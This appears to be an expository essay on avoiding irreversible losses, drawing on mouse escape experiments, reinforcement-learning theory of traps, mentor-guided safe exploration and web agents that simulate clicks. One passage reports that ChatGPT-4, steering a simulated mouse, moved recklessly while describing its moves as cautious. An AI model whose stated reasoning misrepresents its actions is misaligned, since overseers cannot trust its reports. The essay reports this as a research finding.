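In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) trained artificial agents in a simulated copy of the arena, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for an air blast. The main agent's success rate of about 80% was close to the mice's 86%, but the agent and the mice behaved very differently.

| Measure | Mice | Trained agent |
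|---|---|---|
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Crossings that mostly followed a wall | About 70% | 0% |
| Crossings with a wait near the start | 27.7% | 0% |
| Average number of steps | 14.0 | 7.1 |

The agent took short routes through the middle and never waited to find out where the robot was. It began to avoid the robot only after several air blasts, whereas the mice did so after one. Han and colleagues conclude that such agents lack an instinct for self-preservation and risk "death" for small gains in efficiency.

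The agent learns a world model from experience and uses it to compare possible sequences of actions before choosing one. It was reckless even though it planned ahead, so the mice's caution isn't evidence that they plan.

Part of the explanation is what the agent had to lose. If $p$ is its chance of crossing safely, and it gets nothing for staying where it is, then crossing is worth

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1,$$

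which is positive whenever $p$ is above one half. An agent that expects to succeed 80% of the time should therefore go. The training also discounts rewards that come later, so waiting has a cost. Han and colleagues chose equal values because a sip of water and a puff of air are both mild, but a mouse may treat a large moving object that attacks it as a threat to its life. If capture cost 200 instead of 1, crossing would be worthwhile only when $p$ was above about 99.5%.

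Han and colleagues tried something close to this by making the penalty for capture count 200 times as much in training. The agent then explored more widely and kept closer to the walls, but it still didn't wait at the entrance. To make it wait, they also lowered the value of situations where the agent's estimates for different actions were far apart. Those estimates spread out sharply when the robot appeared or came closer. With both changes, the agent waited in 32.4% of crossings and took 13.9 steps on average.

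After the changes, the parts of the arena that the agent visited overlapped 86.1% with those the mice visited, up from 20.9%. That figure ignores how often the agent and the mice visited each part, and the agent still used the middle more than the mice did. More importantly, Han and colleagues designed the changes to make the agent behave like a mouse. Their success shows that one simple rule about uncertainty can produce waiting, but it does not show that mice use the same rule or that they wait because they have worked out what they might learn by waiting.

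Han and colleagues also had the language model ChatGPT-4 steer the simulated mouse. The model moved the mouse straight into the arena while describing the movement as cautious, so its written reasoning did not reliably reflect its behavior. They ran only a few trials, and the model is several generations old.

### Escape by remembered subgoals

Experiments without a robot show more clearly what mice know when they flee. In *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, mice in the open always ran for shelter when they heard a threatening sound. Mice already inside the shelter ran only 6% of the time, although the sound was almost as loud there. The mice had also located the shelter before they started running. Escape in mice is therefore more than a reflex triggered by a noise, but it need not involve planning, since a mouse could remember the direction of the shelter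 and run that way.

In *Mice learn multi-step routes by memorizing subgoal locations* (2021), Shamash, Olesen and colleagues put an obstacle between mice and their shelter. At first, a frightened mouse ran straight towards the shelter and found its way round the obstacle by touch or sight. After about twenty minutes in the arena, it ran first to the obstacle's edge and then to the shelter. As Cashin-Garbutt reports in *Navigating to safety by memorising subgoals* (2021), mice did this even in the dark, so they must have remembered where the edge was.

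When the researchers removed the obstacle, many mice still ran to where its edge had been, so what looks like a two-step plan may not be one. The mice did the same when looking for food, so the detour wasn't just a result of panic. A planner would have taken the shortcut if it knew the obstacle was gone, but would have made the same detour if it hadn't yet noticed, so the detour alone can't show how the mice chose it.

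In *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023) found better evidence by interfering with mice as they explored. Mice in a new arena make a few spontaneous runs towards the edge of an obstacle, even with no threat present. The researchers fitted mice with an optical fibre so that light could stimulate a part of the brain involved in movement. Whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line on its way to the edge, a two-second pulse of light made it stop and turn. The mice could still reach the edge by other paths, and they explored it as much as other mice did. The researchers then removed the obstacle and played a frightening sound.

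| What the mice could do while exploring | Escapes aimed at the missing edge |
|---|---|
| Run freely | 42% |
| No direct runs to the edge | 13% |
| Two direct runs to the edge, then no more | 65% |
| Run to the edge, but not straight on to the shelter | 55% |

The mice had to practise running to the edge before they would use it as a subgoal. If they had simply built a map from what they saw and planned a route on it, stopping a few runs should have made little difference. The result in the third row also rules out the possibility that the light had merely taught the mice to avoid that route.

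Yet the mice did more than repeat a movement that had worked. They learned the subgoal even when they couldn't run straight on to the shelter afterwards. They also used it from starting points where they had never practised. Whether they used it depended on their position relative to the obstacle, not on how close they were to an earlier run. From a point between the obstacle's former position and the shelter, they ran directly to the shelter.

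Shamash and colleagues describe this as a combination of learning by action and learning by map. The mouse remembers a useful place and roughly where in the arena it applies, so it doesn't have to work out a route while being chased. This requires memory and a representation of space, but it doesn't require the mouse to compare possible futures as it escapes. It is less flexible than planning, as the detours around a missing obstacle show.

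A strategy like this can still protect an animal from a danger it has never met. According to *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice that have explored a new arena with more than one route to a shelter tend to flee by the shortest one, even though nothing has threatened them there before. They learn the layout by exploring, but they don't need to learn from experience which escape route is best. They favour routes that are short and point towards the shelter. Evolution seems to have supplied this rule, and a mouse can apply it without simulating a chase.

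### Routes that mice have not practised

None of these escape experiments requires a mouse to plan, so they don't show whether mice can. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, built a task without a predator to distinguish planning from simpler strategies that can look like it. Mice moved among 36 small towers joined by removable walkways, and a light showed which tower held water. The goal changed at random on every trial, so repeating a favourite route rarely helped. The researchers also chose mazes in which the shortest path often led away from the goal at first, so a mouse that just headed towards the light would often miss that path.

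Across nearly 60,000 journeys, the mice strongly preferred the shortest available path and had a weaker tendency to head straight for the goal. On their first day in each of the last two mazes, they chose correctly more often than chance at junctions where the shortest path and the straight line to the goal led in different directions. A list giving the right direction from every tower to every other would need 1,260 entries, and a mouse could hardly have practised them all in one session. This is the best evidence here that mice use a model of their surroundings to choose a route. It doesn't show whether they work through the path step by step or use a quicker calculation on a stored map. The mice could also take their time, because nothing was hunting them.

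## Losses that cannot be undone

When the robot caught a mouse, the mouse got a blast of air and could try again on its next crossing, but a mouse that a cat catches has no chance to use what it learned. Trial and error works only for an agent that survives its errors, so an agent needs another way to avoid mistakes it can't recover from.

### What makes a loss irreversible

A loss is irreversible if the agent could have achieved some goal before it and cannot achieve that goal afterwards, whatever it does. Let $W_g(s)$ be the best chance that any policy has of achieving goal $g$ from situation $s$. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ is an irreversible loss if, for at least one goal,

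$$W_g(s) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad W_g(s') = 0.$$

Whether a loss can be undone doesn't depend on its size. A farmer whose harvest fails can plant again next year, but someone who burns the only copy of a letter can never reread it. Even missing a train is a loss that cannot be undone, because the goal of catching that train is gone. Death is the extreme case, since it removes nearly every goal at once.

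Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that makes regret grow in proportion to time, however well the agent acts afterwards. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per round until it takes a wrong action, after which it earns nothing. If it makes this mistake in round 10, its regret is about 990 points after 1,000 rounds and about 9,990 after 10,000.

Averages can hide such a loss. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 for each time step. A safe route takes 20 steps. A direct route takes 10, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but the average for a single trip leaves out the deliveries that a destroyed robot will never make. A robot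 that always goes direct has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and from the 23rd trip onwards its expected total is lower than that of a robot on the safe route.

### Two islands that look the same

The delivery robot's owner at least knows the risk. Suppose instead that an agent is stranded for 1,000 days on one of two islands and can't tell which. Both have roots that provide one unit of food a day and a red berry the agent has never tried. On the deadly island, the berry kills at once. On the rich island, it provides two units a day for as long as the agent stays.

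| When the agent first eats the berry | Food lost on the deadly island | Food lost on the rich island |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Day 201 | 800 | 200 |
| Never | 0 | 1,000 |

The two losses always add up to 1,000, so no rule can keep both below 500. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the expected losses still add up to 1,000. A longer stay doesn't help either, since doubling the stay doubles the losses. If the berry on the deadly island only made the agent too ill to eat for a day, the agent could find out which island it was on by tasting the berry once, and it would lose one unit however long it stayed.

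Reasoning alone can't solve the problem. Until the agent eats the berry, it sees exactly the same things on both islands, so any calculation based on what it has seen gives the same answer on both. The agent can still act on a probability. If $p$ is the chance that this is the deadly island, eating the berry on the first day is worth $2{,}000(1-p)$ units on average, which is more than 1,000 only if $p$ is below one half. A planner that calculates this correctly can still die if its estimate of $p$ is badly wrong.

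Now suppose the agent finds dead birds under the berry bushes. A purely reactive agent with no response to dead birds learns nothing from them. A planner that knows birds eat berries might raise $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9, which lowers the value of eating the berry to 200 units, so it keeps eating roots. Reasoning protects the planner only because it has seen the birds, just as the planner at the fallen bridge needed to know that unsupported objects fall.

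### Surviving ten dangers

When an agent does have such information, foresight can make a large difference to its survival. Suppose it will meet ten kinds of danger, and the first meeting with each kills it with probability 0.1. If it survives a danger once, it recognises and avoids that danger from then on. An agent that learns only in this way survives all ten with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

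Consider an agent that faces ten independent risks, each with a 10% chance of being fatal. If it foresees and avoids eight of them, it survives with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If it foresees each of those eight only nine times in ten, it still survives with probability of about 0.75.

These figures assume that the risks are independent, meaning that surviving one danger doesn't change an agent's chance of surviving another. Suppose instead that one agent in ten is too frail to survive any of the dangers and the rest can survive them all. Each danger is still fatal to a tenth of the agents, but 90% of those that learn by experience survive all ten. Foreseeing eight then adds nothing, because the other two kill the frail agents anyway. At the opposite extreme, each danger might be fatal to a different tenth of the agents. None of those that learn only by experience would then survive, while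 80% of those that foresaw eight dangers would.

### Why trying everything ends badly

An agent might still aim to be thorough enough to eventually find the best action everywhere. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this is dangerous. The paper studies *asymptotically optimal* agents. In every environment a computer program could describe, such an agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it then is. This standard is weak in one respect, because an agent in a trap meets it when it can do no better from there.

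Their theorem states that, under one assumption about the real environment, any such agent will with probability 1 be either destroyed or incapacitated. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent often passes a cliff, but after a certain day never jumps off it again.
2. Imagine another environment that has looked exactly the same so far, except that one more jump would bring the highest possible reward for ever.
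3. An agent that never jumps again does badly in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep jumping now and then, and must keep trying everything else that it repeatedly has the chance to do.
4. If each jump destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, it survives $n$ jumps with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Even if $\varepsilon$ is only 0.001, the chance of surviving 10,000 jumps is about 1 in 22,000.

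The agent escapes destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can nearly always destroy itself in some way. They accept that the label won't fit every case. For example, nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself.

The assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, is that nothing the agent can do in its real environment will keep its reward close to the maximum forever. If an agent had such a reward, nothing untried could be much better, so it could stop exploring. They add that every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time keeps trying everything even without this assumption.

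But the proof depends at least as much on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, however far-fetched. One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to test the possibility.

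An agent that weighs probabilities can stop exploring. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 ever after, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that the date will never come. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for the safe one. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls below 1%. Another attempt then has a value below 0.46, so the agent gives up. It may miss the larger reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable.

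### Why learning guarantees rule out fatal mistakes

Many theorems about learning avoid these difficulties by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, show what the assumption achieves. They define the *diameter* of an environment as the average number of steps needed to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best route. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor, their algorithm's total regret is at most

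$$D\,S\sqrt{A\,T}$$

- $D$ is the diameter.
- $S$ is the number of states, and $A$ is the number of actions.
- $T$ is the number of steps that the agent has taken.

With 20 states, 5 actions and a diameter of 10, this comes to 0.45 points per step after a million steps and 0.045 after a hundred million. The agent can risk exploring because after a bad move it needs only about $D$ steps to get back to where it wants to be. If there is no way back from some state, $D$ is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing. The algorithm also assumes the most favourable environment that fits its experience so far. That is an efficient way to learn when mistakes do little harm, but on the islands it would sooner or later lead the agent to eat the berry.

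Some theorems let the agent start again after each attempt, which is realistic for a video game but not for surgery. Others measure regret only from the agent's present position, so an agent that has ruined everything can still score perfectly from then on. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly later. The theorems that tie competence to a world model, including Nayebi's for fully visible environments, also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

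### Where knowledge of untried dangers comes from

An agent that hasn't tried an action needs evidence about it from somewhere else. Some comes from its ancestors as inherited reflexes, such as a vole's dodge when a bird dives at it. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes evolution as a slow outer process, with death as its feedback, that shapes the faster learning of individuals. This feedback contains very little information. The essay compares it to learning only whether a business goes bankrupt, with no way to tell which of a million decisions was to blame. Inherited reflexes therefore work best against dangers that killed many ancestors in much the same way.

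Pain lets an individual learn from injuries it survives. A hot stove hurts before it does serious damage, so a child who touches one briefly learns to avoid a much worse burn. This works for dangers that build up gradually or come in mild forms, but carbon monoxide can kill without causing any pain.

An agent that learns by watching others leaves the risk to them. If another castaway eats the berry first, the agent finds out which island it is on without tasting anything. It still has to infer that the berry would affect it in the same way.

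A mentor can provide the same information without anyone dying. In Kosoy's method, the agent can hand a decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. Suppose the advisor has at least a 10% chance each day of eating the berry if it is the best food. If he eats it, the agent knows it is safe. If the berry were the best food, the chance that he would eat only roots for 50 days would be at most about 0.5%, so after 50 days of roots the agent can reasonably give up on the berry. Kosoy proves that if the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the upper bound on its total regret grows only eightfold and the number of decisions it hands over roughly doubles. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and possible environments.

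*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a deliberately cautious agent that has a mentor. The agent keeps its most likely models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models. If it thinks the two islands are equally likely, it keeps both models and doesn't eat the berry. It would eat the berry only once it was more than 95% sure of being on the rich island. When the mentor seems likely to do much better than this cautious plan, the agent lets the mentor choose.

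Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event of a given kind unless its mentor has caused one first, even if its designers can't say exactly which events they fear. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and asks for help less and less often. However, the exact method needs far too much computation to use. The guarantee also covers harmless new events as well as disasters, so the agent may pass up good discoveries.

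Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested a less cautious agent with a mentor in a simulated 10-by-10 grid, where each square had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where every trap was but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, the agent collected more reward on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than the mentor, to whom it handed only about 7% of its decisions. But the agent had a mentor who knew every trap, and its designers don't guarantee that it is safe when it acts on its own beliefs.

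An overseer who only watches and intervenes has a harder job than a mentor who chooses the actions, because a danger may be hard to recognise in somebody else's plan. The overseer also has to intervene in time. *Trial without Error (2017)* treated letting the paddle get too close to the bottom of the screen in the video game Pong as a catastrophe, which an overseer could prevent at the last moment by moving the paddle up. Other catastrophes are already unavoidable just before they happen, so the overseer would have to foresee them.

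An agent can also explore by itself if it takes only steps that it can probably reverse. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a novice who at first flies a model helicopter low enough to land it safely by switching it off. Their agent may explore only in ways that leave it at least a chosen probability of getting home if someone recalls it. The existence of a way home isn't enough, because an agent that doesn't know which of two paths leads there may take the wrong one and get stuck.

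They tested this with a simulated rover on real terrain data from Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but not up them. They measured what it learned by how much its uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of getting home | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A safety rule can therefore help an agent learn more by keeping it able to move. But the rover began with satellite measurements of the terrain and could see nearby slopes before driving onto them. Without this information, it couldn't have judged which moves were reversible. On the islands, the same rule would forbid the berry, so the agent would survive on the deadly island but miss out on 1,000 units on the rich one.

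Both the rover and the castaway who finds dead birds rely on inference from similar cases. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes (2016)* bases exploration on this inference, with an agent that starts from places already known to be safe and carefully works outwards. Plaut and colleagues add a mentor. In familiar situations, their agent acts on what it has learned, and it asks the mentor for help when nothing in its experience is similar enough. They prove that its average regret relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both fall towards zero over time, even if it never sees the same situation twice and some mistakes are permanent.

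The guarantee weakens quickly as situations differ in more ways. To halve the limit on its average regret, the agent needs about 16 times as long if situations differ along a single dimension, such as temperature, and about four million times as long if they differ along ten. An agent in a complicated world would need a much better way of telling which differences matter.

### Web agents that simulate a click

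Programs that use websites on someone's behalf must often choose whether to take actions that cannot be undone, such as placing an order or sending a message. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a web agent that predicts the result of a click before making it. A language model suggests several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. It then describes how each remaining action would change the page, and scores the predicted result as 1 if it would complete the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. The agent takes the action with the highest average score, then repeats the process on the new page.

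Gu and colleagues compared their agent with a reactive agent and with one that searched by trying actions on the actual pages and then going back. That search needs a website the researchers can reset, so they could run it only on VisualWebArena, a set of practice sites.

| Tasks completed | Reactive | Simulates first | Searches real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 17.6% | About 23% | 26.2% |
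| Online-Mind2Web | 26.0% | 37.0% | Not possible |
| Mind2Web-Live | 20.2% | 25.0% | Not possible |

On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, the simulating agent took about 3 minutes per task and the searching agent about 13. When Gu and colleagues had the model score actions without predicting their results, most of the improvement disappeared, so the predictions were useful. When the agent simulated further ahead, by two or three steps, it still beat the reactive agent, but by less, because the model simulated clicks on things that weren't on the page it had predicted.

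These tests counted completed tasks, not unwanted purchases, so they don't show that simulation prevented irreversible losses. The samples were also small. On Mind2Web-Live, the agent completed 26 of 104 tasks with simulation and 21 without it. The tests used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models available, and newer ones may predict further ahead.

More recent studies look directly at when an agent's mistake becomes permanent. *Failure as a Process (2026)* examines failed runs by coding agents and marks the decisive error, the point after which the run never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. An agent may thus have some time to correct an error but may not notice it until that time has passed. Recovery may still have been possible after the second point, since the marker shows only that it did not happen.

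*SecondChance (2026)* restarted 12 models from saved points just after an agent had made an error. In one set of tests, telling the models that something had gone wrong, or where, made almost no difference. Guidance on how to repair the damage raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs, but only 37 of the 70 were complete recoveries. Some errors could not be corrected at all. In the cases where the researchers could pinpoint when correction became impossible, it happened at the mistaken action itself, so the agent would have had to foresee the problem before acting.

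## When reasoning misses a danger or comes too late

In the fallen-bridge example, the planner had an accurate map, few routes to compare, and as much time as it wanted to choose. Without these advantages, an agent that reasons before acting may still end up in danger, sometimes because reasoning took too long.

### Deciding when to flee

An animal has less time to think as a predator gets closer. *The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) describes how the animal's defences change as the predator approaches. While the animal is safe, it can simulate possible encounters and choose where to feed. Once it notices something suspicious, it checks whether the thing is a threat. If so, it watches the threat, predicts what it will do and looks for a way out. When the predator attacks, reflexes take over and the animal flees or fights. For example, a rat freezes or slips away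 when a cat is some way off, but panics when the cat is close.

The early stages can matter as much as the escape itself. Mobbs and colleagues cite a formula by the ecologists Lima and Dill:

$$P = 1 - e^{-\alpha d T}$$

- $P$ is the chance that a predator kills the animal during some period.
- $\alpha$ is how often the animal meets predators.
- $d$ is the chance that a meeting is fatal.
- $T$ is the time that the animal spends at risk.

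Suppose an animal meets a predator every ten days on average, each meeting has a 10% chance of being fatal, and the animal is at risk for 100 days. Its chance of dying is 63%. Halving the rate of meetings ($\alpha$), the chance that a meeting is fatal ($d$), or the time at risk ($T$) reduces this to 39%. A reflex mainly lowers $d$, because it works only once the predator has appeared. An animal that plans where and when to feed can also lower $\alpha$ and $T$, and it can plan while it is safe.

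*How cognitive and reactive fear circuits optimize escape decisions in humans* (Qi, Hassabis and colleagues, 2018) studied 28 people playing a game in a brain scanner. A virtual predator crept along a runway towards the player's marker, then suddenly attacked. Its colour showed whether it tended to attack from far away, close up or in between. Players earned more the longer they waited before fleeing, but if the predator caught them they lost that round's money and could get an electric shock. They couldn't outrun an attack once it had begun, so they had to predict it and flee beforehand.

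Predators that attacked from far away left players the least time to think. They caught each player 8 times on average, compared with 5 times for those that attacked from a middle distance and 4 for those that attacked from close up. Players fled sooner when the shock would be stronger, but only from predators that attacked from close up. Players seem to have taken the size of the loss into account only when they had time to think.

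The scans showed a similar division. Escapes from early attackers coincided with activity in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region involved in immediate defence, and in the midcingulate cortex, which helps to control movement. Escapes from late attackers coincided with activity in the hippocampus and parts of the cortex involved in memory and flexible choice. This fits the account by Mobbs and colleagues, but it doesn't show that players planned their escapes from late attackers and reacted to early ones, since activity in a region doesn't reveal what the region is calculating. Even the quickest escapes depended on using earlier rounds to predict an attack, so they weren't reflexes like a vole's dodge.

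People can also behave flexibly with very little time. In *Functional sophistication in human escape* (Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues, 2023), people picked fruit in virtual reality until an animal charged at them. They had either 1.5 or 5 seconds to start running to a shelter. In one test, 30 players began some rounds with an invisible shield that they knew would protect them. The first time a panther charged, 3.3% of players with a shield ran to the shelter, compared with 80% of those without one, so running was not a fixed reaction to the panther. But shielded players still picked less fruit and looked around more than when no animal appeared, which suggests that part of their response was automatic.

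They knew about the shield before the panther appeared, so they could have decided in advance to stay put instead of working out a plan in a second and a half. Sporrer and colleagues also say that people might fall back on simpler methods if they had less than 1.5 seconds.

### Traps that a search overlooks

An agent with plenty of time can still look in the wrong places. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied this problem in chess in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*. They say a player falls into a trap by making a move that lets the opponent force a win within a few moves. The trap's level is the number of moves both sides then make before the game ends, so in a level-5 trap the opponent moves three times and the player twice.

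Such traps are surprisingly common. Ramanujan and colleagues examined the positions in 200 grandmaster games after 47 moves, counting both sides' moves. In about 12% of these positions, the player whose turn it was could have fallen into a trap of level 5 or lower. In games where a program chose a third of the moves at random, the figure was as high as 15%.

An exhaustive search finds any trap within its depth because it tries every move and every reply. But with 30 legal moves at each turn, looking six moves ahead means checking 729 million sequences, so a program has good reason to examine only a sample. UCT, a popular sampling method, rates each move by the average result of the continuations it has tried. Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey plan in much the same way.

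Averaging can hide a trap. Suppose the opponent has 30 possible moves at each turn and only one of them keeps the forced win. If the search chose the opponent's moves at random, it would follow a level-5 trap to its end once in 27,000 attempts, and the other attempts would make the player's mistake look harmless. UCT gradually tries the opponent's better moves more often, but only after earlier attempts have shown that they are better.

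Ramanujan and colleagues compared UCT's ratings of good moves with its ratings of moves into traps, using one position for each trap level. A guaranteed loss should get a rating of -1.

| Level of trap | UCT's rating of its best move | UCT's rating of the move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.083 | -0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | -0.012 |
| 5 | -0.056 | -0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

In level-5 and level-7 traps, UCT rated the losing move almost as highly as the move it ranked best. It did little better when it started inside the trap and examined ten times as many positions as an exhaustive search needed. In a level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its time on positions beyond the end of the winning line it missed.

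Sampling works better in Go, where players win by controlling territory and the game is very unlikely to end suddenly. It can also work in chess. Leela Chess Zero uses sampling and is one of the strongest engines, presumably because its trained network directs the search towards dangerous replies. Exhaustive search misses any loss that lies even one move beyond its depth.

Searching further can even lead to worse choices. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, analysed invented games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. In the harshest version, a player who is winning always has exactly one move that keeps the win. Suppose each player has two moves to choose from and White is winning. If White makes the right move, Black can't change the result, so all the positions after Black's reply are still wins for White. If White makes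 the wrong move, half of them are, because Black may give the win back. Deeper in the game, both players have had more chances to go wrong, and the difference fades:

| Moves ahead, counting both sides | Positions won for White after the right move | After the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

A search that spread its effort evenly and averaged the results would get worse at telling the two moves apart as it looked deeper, even if it judged every position correctly. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT can fail this way, but only with an extreme setting. For a search of 1,000 positions, the number that controls how evenly UCT explores would have to be about 8,500, whereas the 2010 chess experiments used 0.4. Nguyen and Ramanujan's experiments suggest that the problem also arises in a range of other games of this kind.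 Chess sometimes resembles the harshest version of these games. In 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, a strong engine judged that more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move would have given the other side the advantage.

### Plans that the model overrates

A chess program at least knows the rules perfectly. Most planners have to rely on a model that is sometimes wrong, and over a long plan small errors add up. If each predicted step is right with probability 0.95, the chance that a 20-step prediction is right throughout is

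$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

To be right throughout nine times in ten, the model would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes the errors are independent. If they came from one missing fact, they would tend to occur together, and more of the predictions would be completely right. Many errors are also harmless, since a traveller can be wrong about the weather and still take the right road. An agent can often correct the rest by planning again after each step, but this doesn't help if it discovers the error only after serious harm, such as a fall into a gorge.

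Choosing the plan that looks best makes model errors more dangerous. Suppose 100 routes lead to food. Ninety-nine are safe and worth 6. The other crosses a collapsed bridge, but the agent's map shows the bridge standing, so the agent rates that route at 10. An agent that picked routes at random would have a 1 in 100 chance of taking it on each trip. An agent that picks the highest-rated route takes it on the first trip, because the map's error makes it look best. If the map had instead shown a sound bridge as collapsed, the agent would only have missed some better food.

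A planner that picks the highest-rated plan can still favor overrated plans when the model's errors cancel out on average. Suppose ten plans are all worth 0, and the model independently rates each one either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. The planner will choose an overrated plan unless the model has underrated all ten, which happens about once in a thousand times. Considering more plans can make the overrating worse. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the highest rating among ten worthless plans averages about 15, and among a thousand it averages about 32.

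One remedy is to judge plans with more than one model. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, for example, compares plans by the worst outcome that any of its models predicts, so it would reject the route over the bridge if any model showed that the bridge was down. If all the models relied on the same old map, it would still choose that route.

### Stopping at the first large loss

People save effort by not thinking every option through. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people stop examining a sequence of moves once it contains a large loss. The 46 players moved between six boxes by pressing one of two buttons, and each move won or lost a known amount. They had to plan two to eight moves, so the longest tasks had 256 possible sequences. Some moves brought a large loss (70, 100 or 140, depending on the group) but opened the way to a gain of 140.

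A loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 leaves a profit of 70, but someone who stops thinking ahead at the loss sees only the loss. Stopping there cost players money in two of the three groups, but not in the group with losses of 140, because that group always had an equally good sequence without a large loss.

Huys and colleagues fitted several mathematical models to the players' choices. In the best one, players sometimes stopped looking ahead at any point, but were more likely to stop just after a large loss. 40 of the 46 players showed this pattern. They were no less likely to stop there when doing so led to a worse result, which suggests an automatic response rather than a sensible way to save effort. Nobody can directly observe a person stop looking ahead, so the evidence depends on how good the model is, but the model correctly predicted 91% of the choices.

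The players' dislike of losing seems too weak to explain their choices by itself. They gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but a loss of 100 would have to count as 240 for a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 to look as bad as a loss of 100 alone. Models that allowed for a dislike of losses also explained the choices better when they included a tendency to stop thinking at a large loss.

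With three moves left, players in the group with losses of 70 often accepted the loss to reach the larger gain. They tended to avoid the same three moves when these came at the end of a five-move sequence.

An agent can safely stop thinking through a plan when it foresees a fatal loss, because no later gain could make up for it. But stopping at any loss can lead people into danger when the safest option starts with one. A family that stops thinking about evacuation as soon as it imagines abandoning the house may never compare that loss with what the flood would do to them if they stayed.

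### Bodily warnings in the Iowa gambling task

Reasoning might matter less if people reacted physically to a bad option before working out what was wrong with it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that emotional reactions, which he called somatic markers, help people choose in this way, sometimes unconsciously. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, which criticises his theory, quotes his similar account of a squirrel that "saw the cat, was jolted by the body state, and ran".

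The best-known test of the theory is the Iowa gambling task. Players turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, but some also bring a loss, and the players don't know which decks pay best.

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per card | $100 | $50 |
| Losses per ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Overall result per ten cards | -$250 | +$250 |

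Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) that healthy players in a card game began to make good choices before they knew which strategy worked best. Their skin's electrical conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, also began to change just before they chose from a risky deck. Patients with prefrontal cortex damage never developed this response, and some kept choosing badly even after working out which decks were bad.

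But the players may have known more than they said. The original experimenters had asked vague questions, such as what the player knew about the game. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the one they would keep if they could use only one. They asked after the first 20 cards and every ten cards after that. Each time, most players' answers favoured one of the two decks that had so far paid them best. Their answers were right more often than their choices. Another 20 students got the original questions and produced much the same results as in 1997, so the vague questions probably explain the difference.

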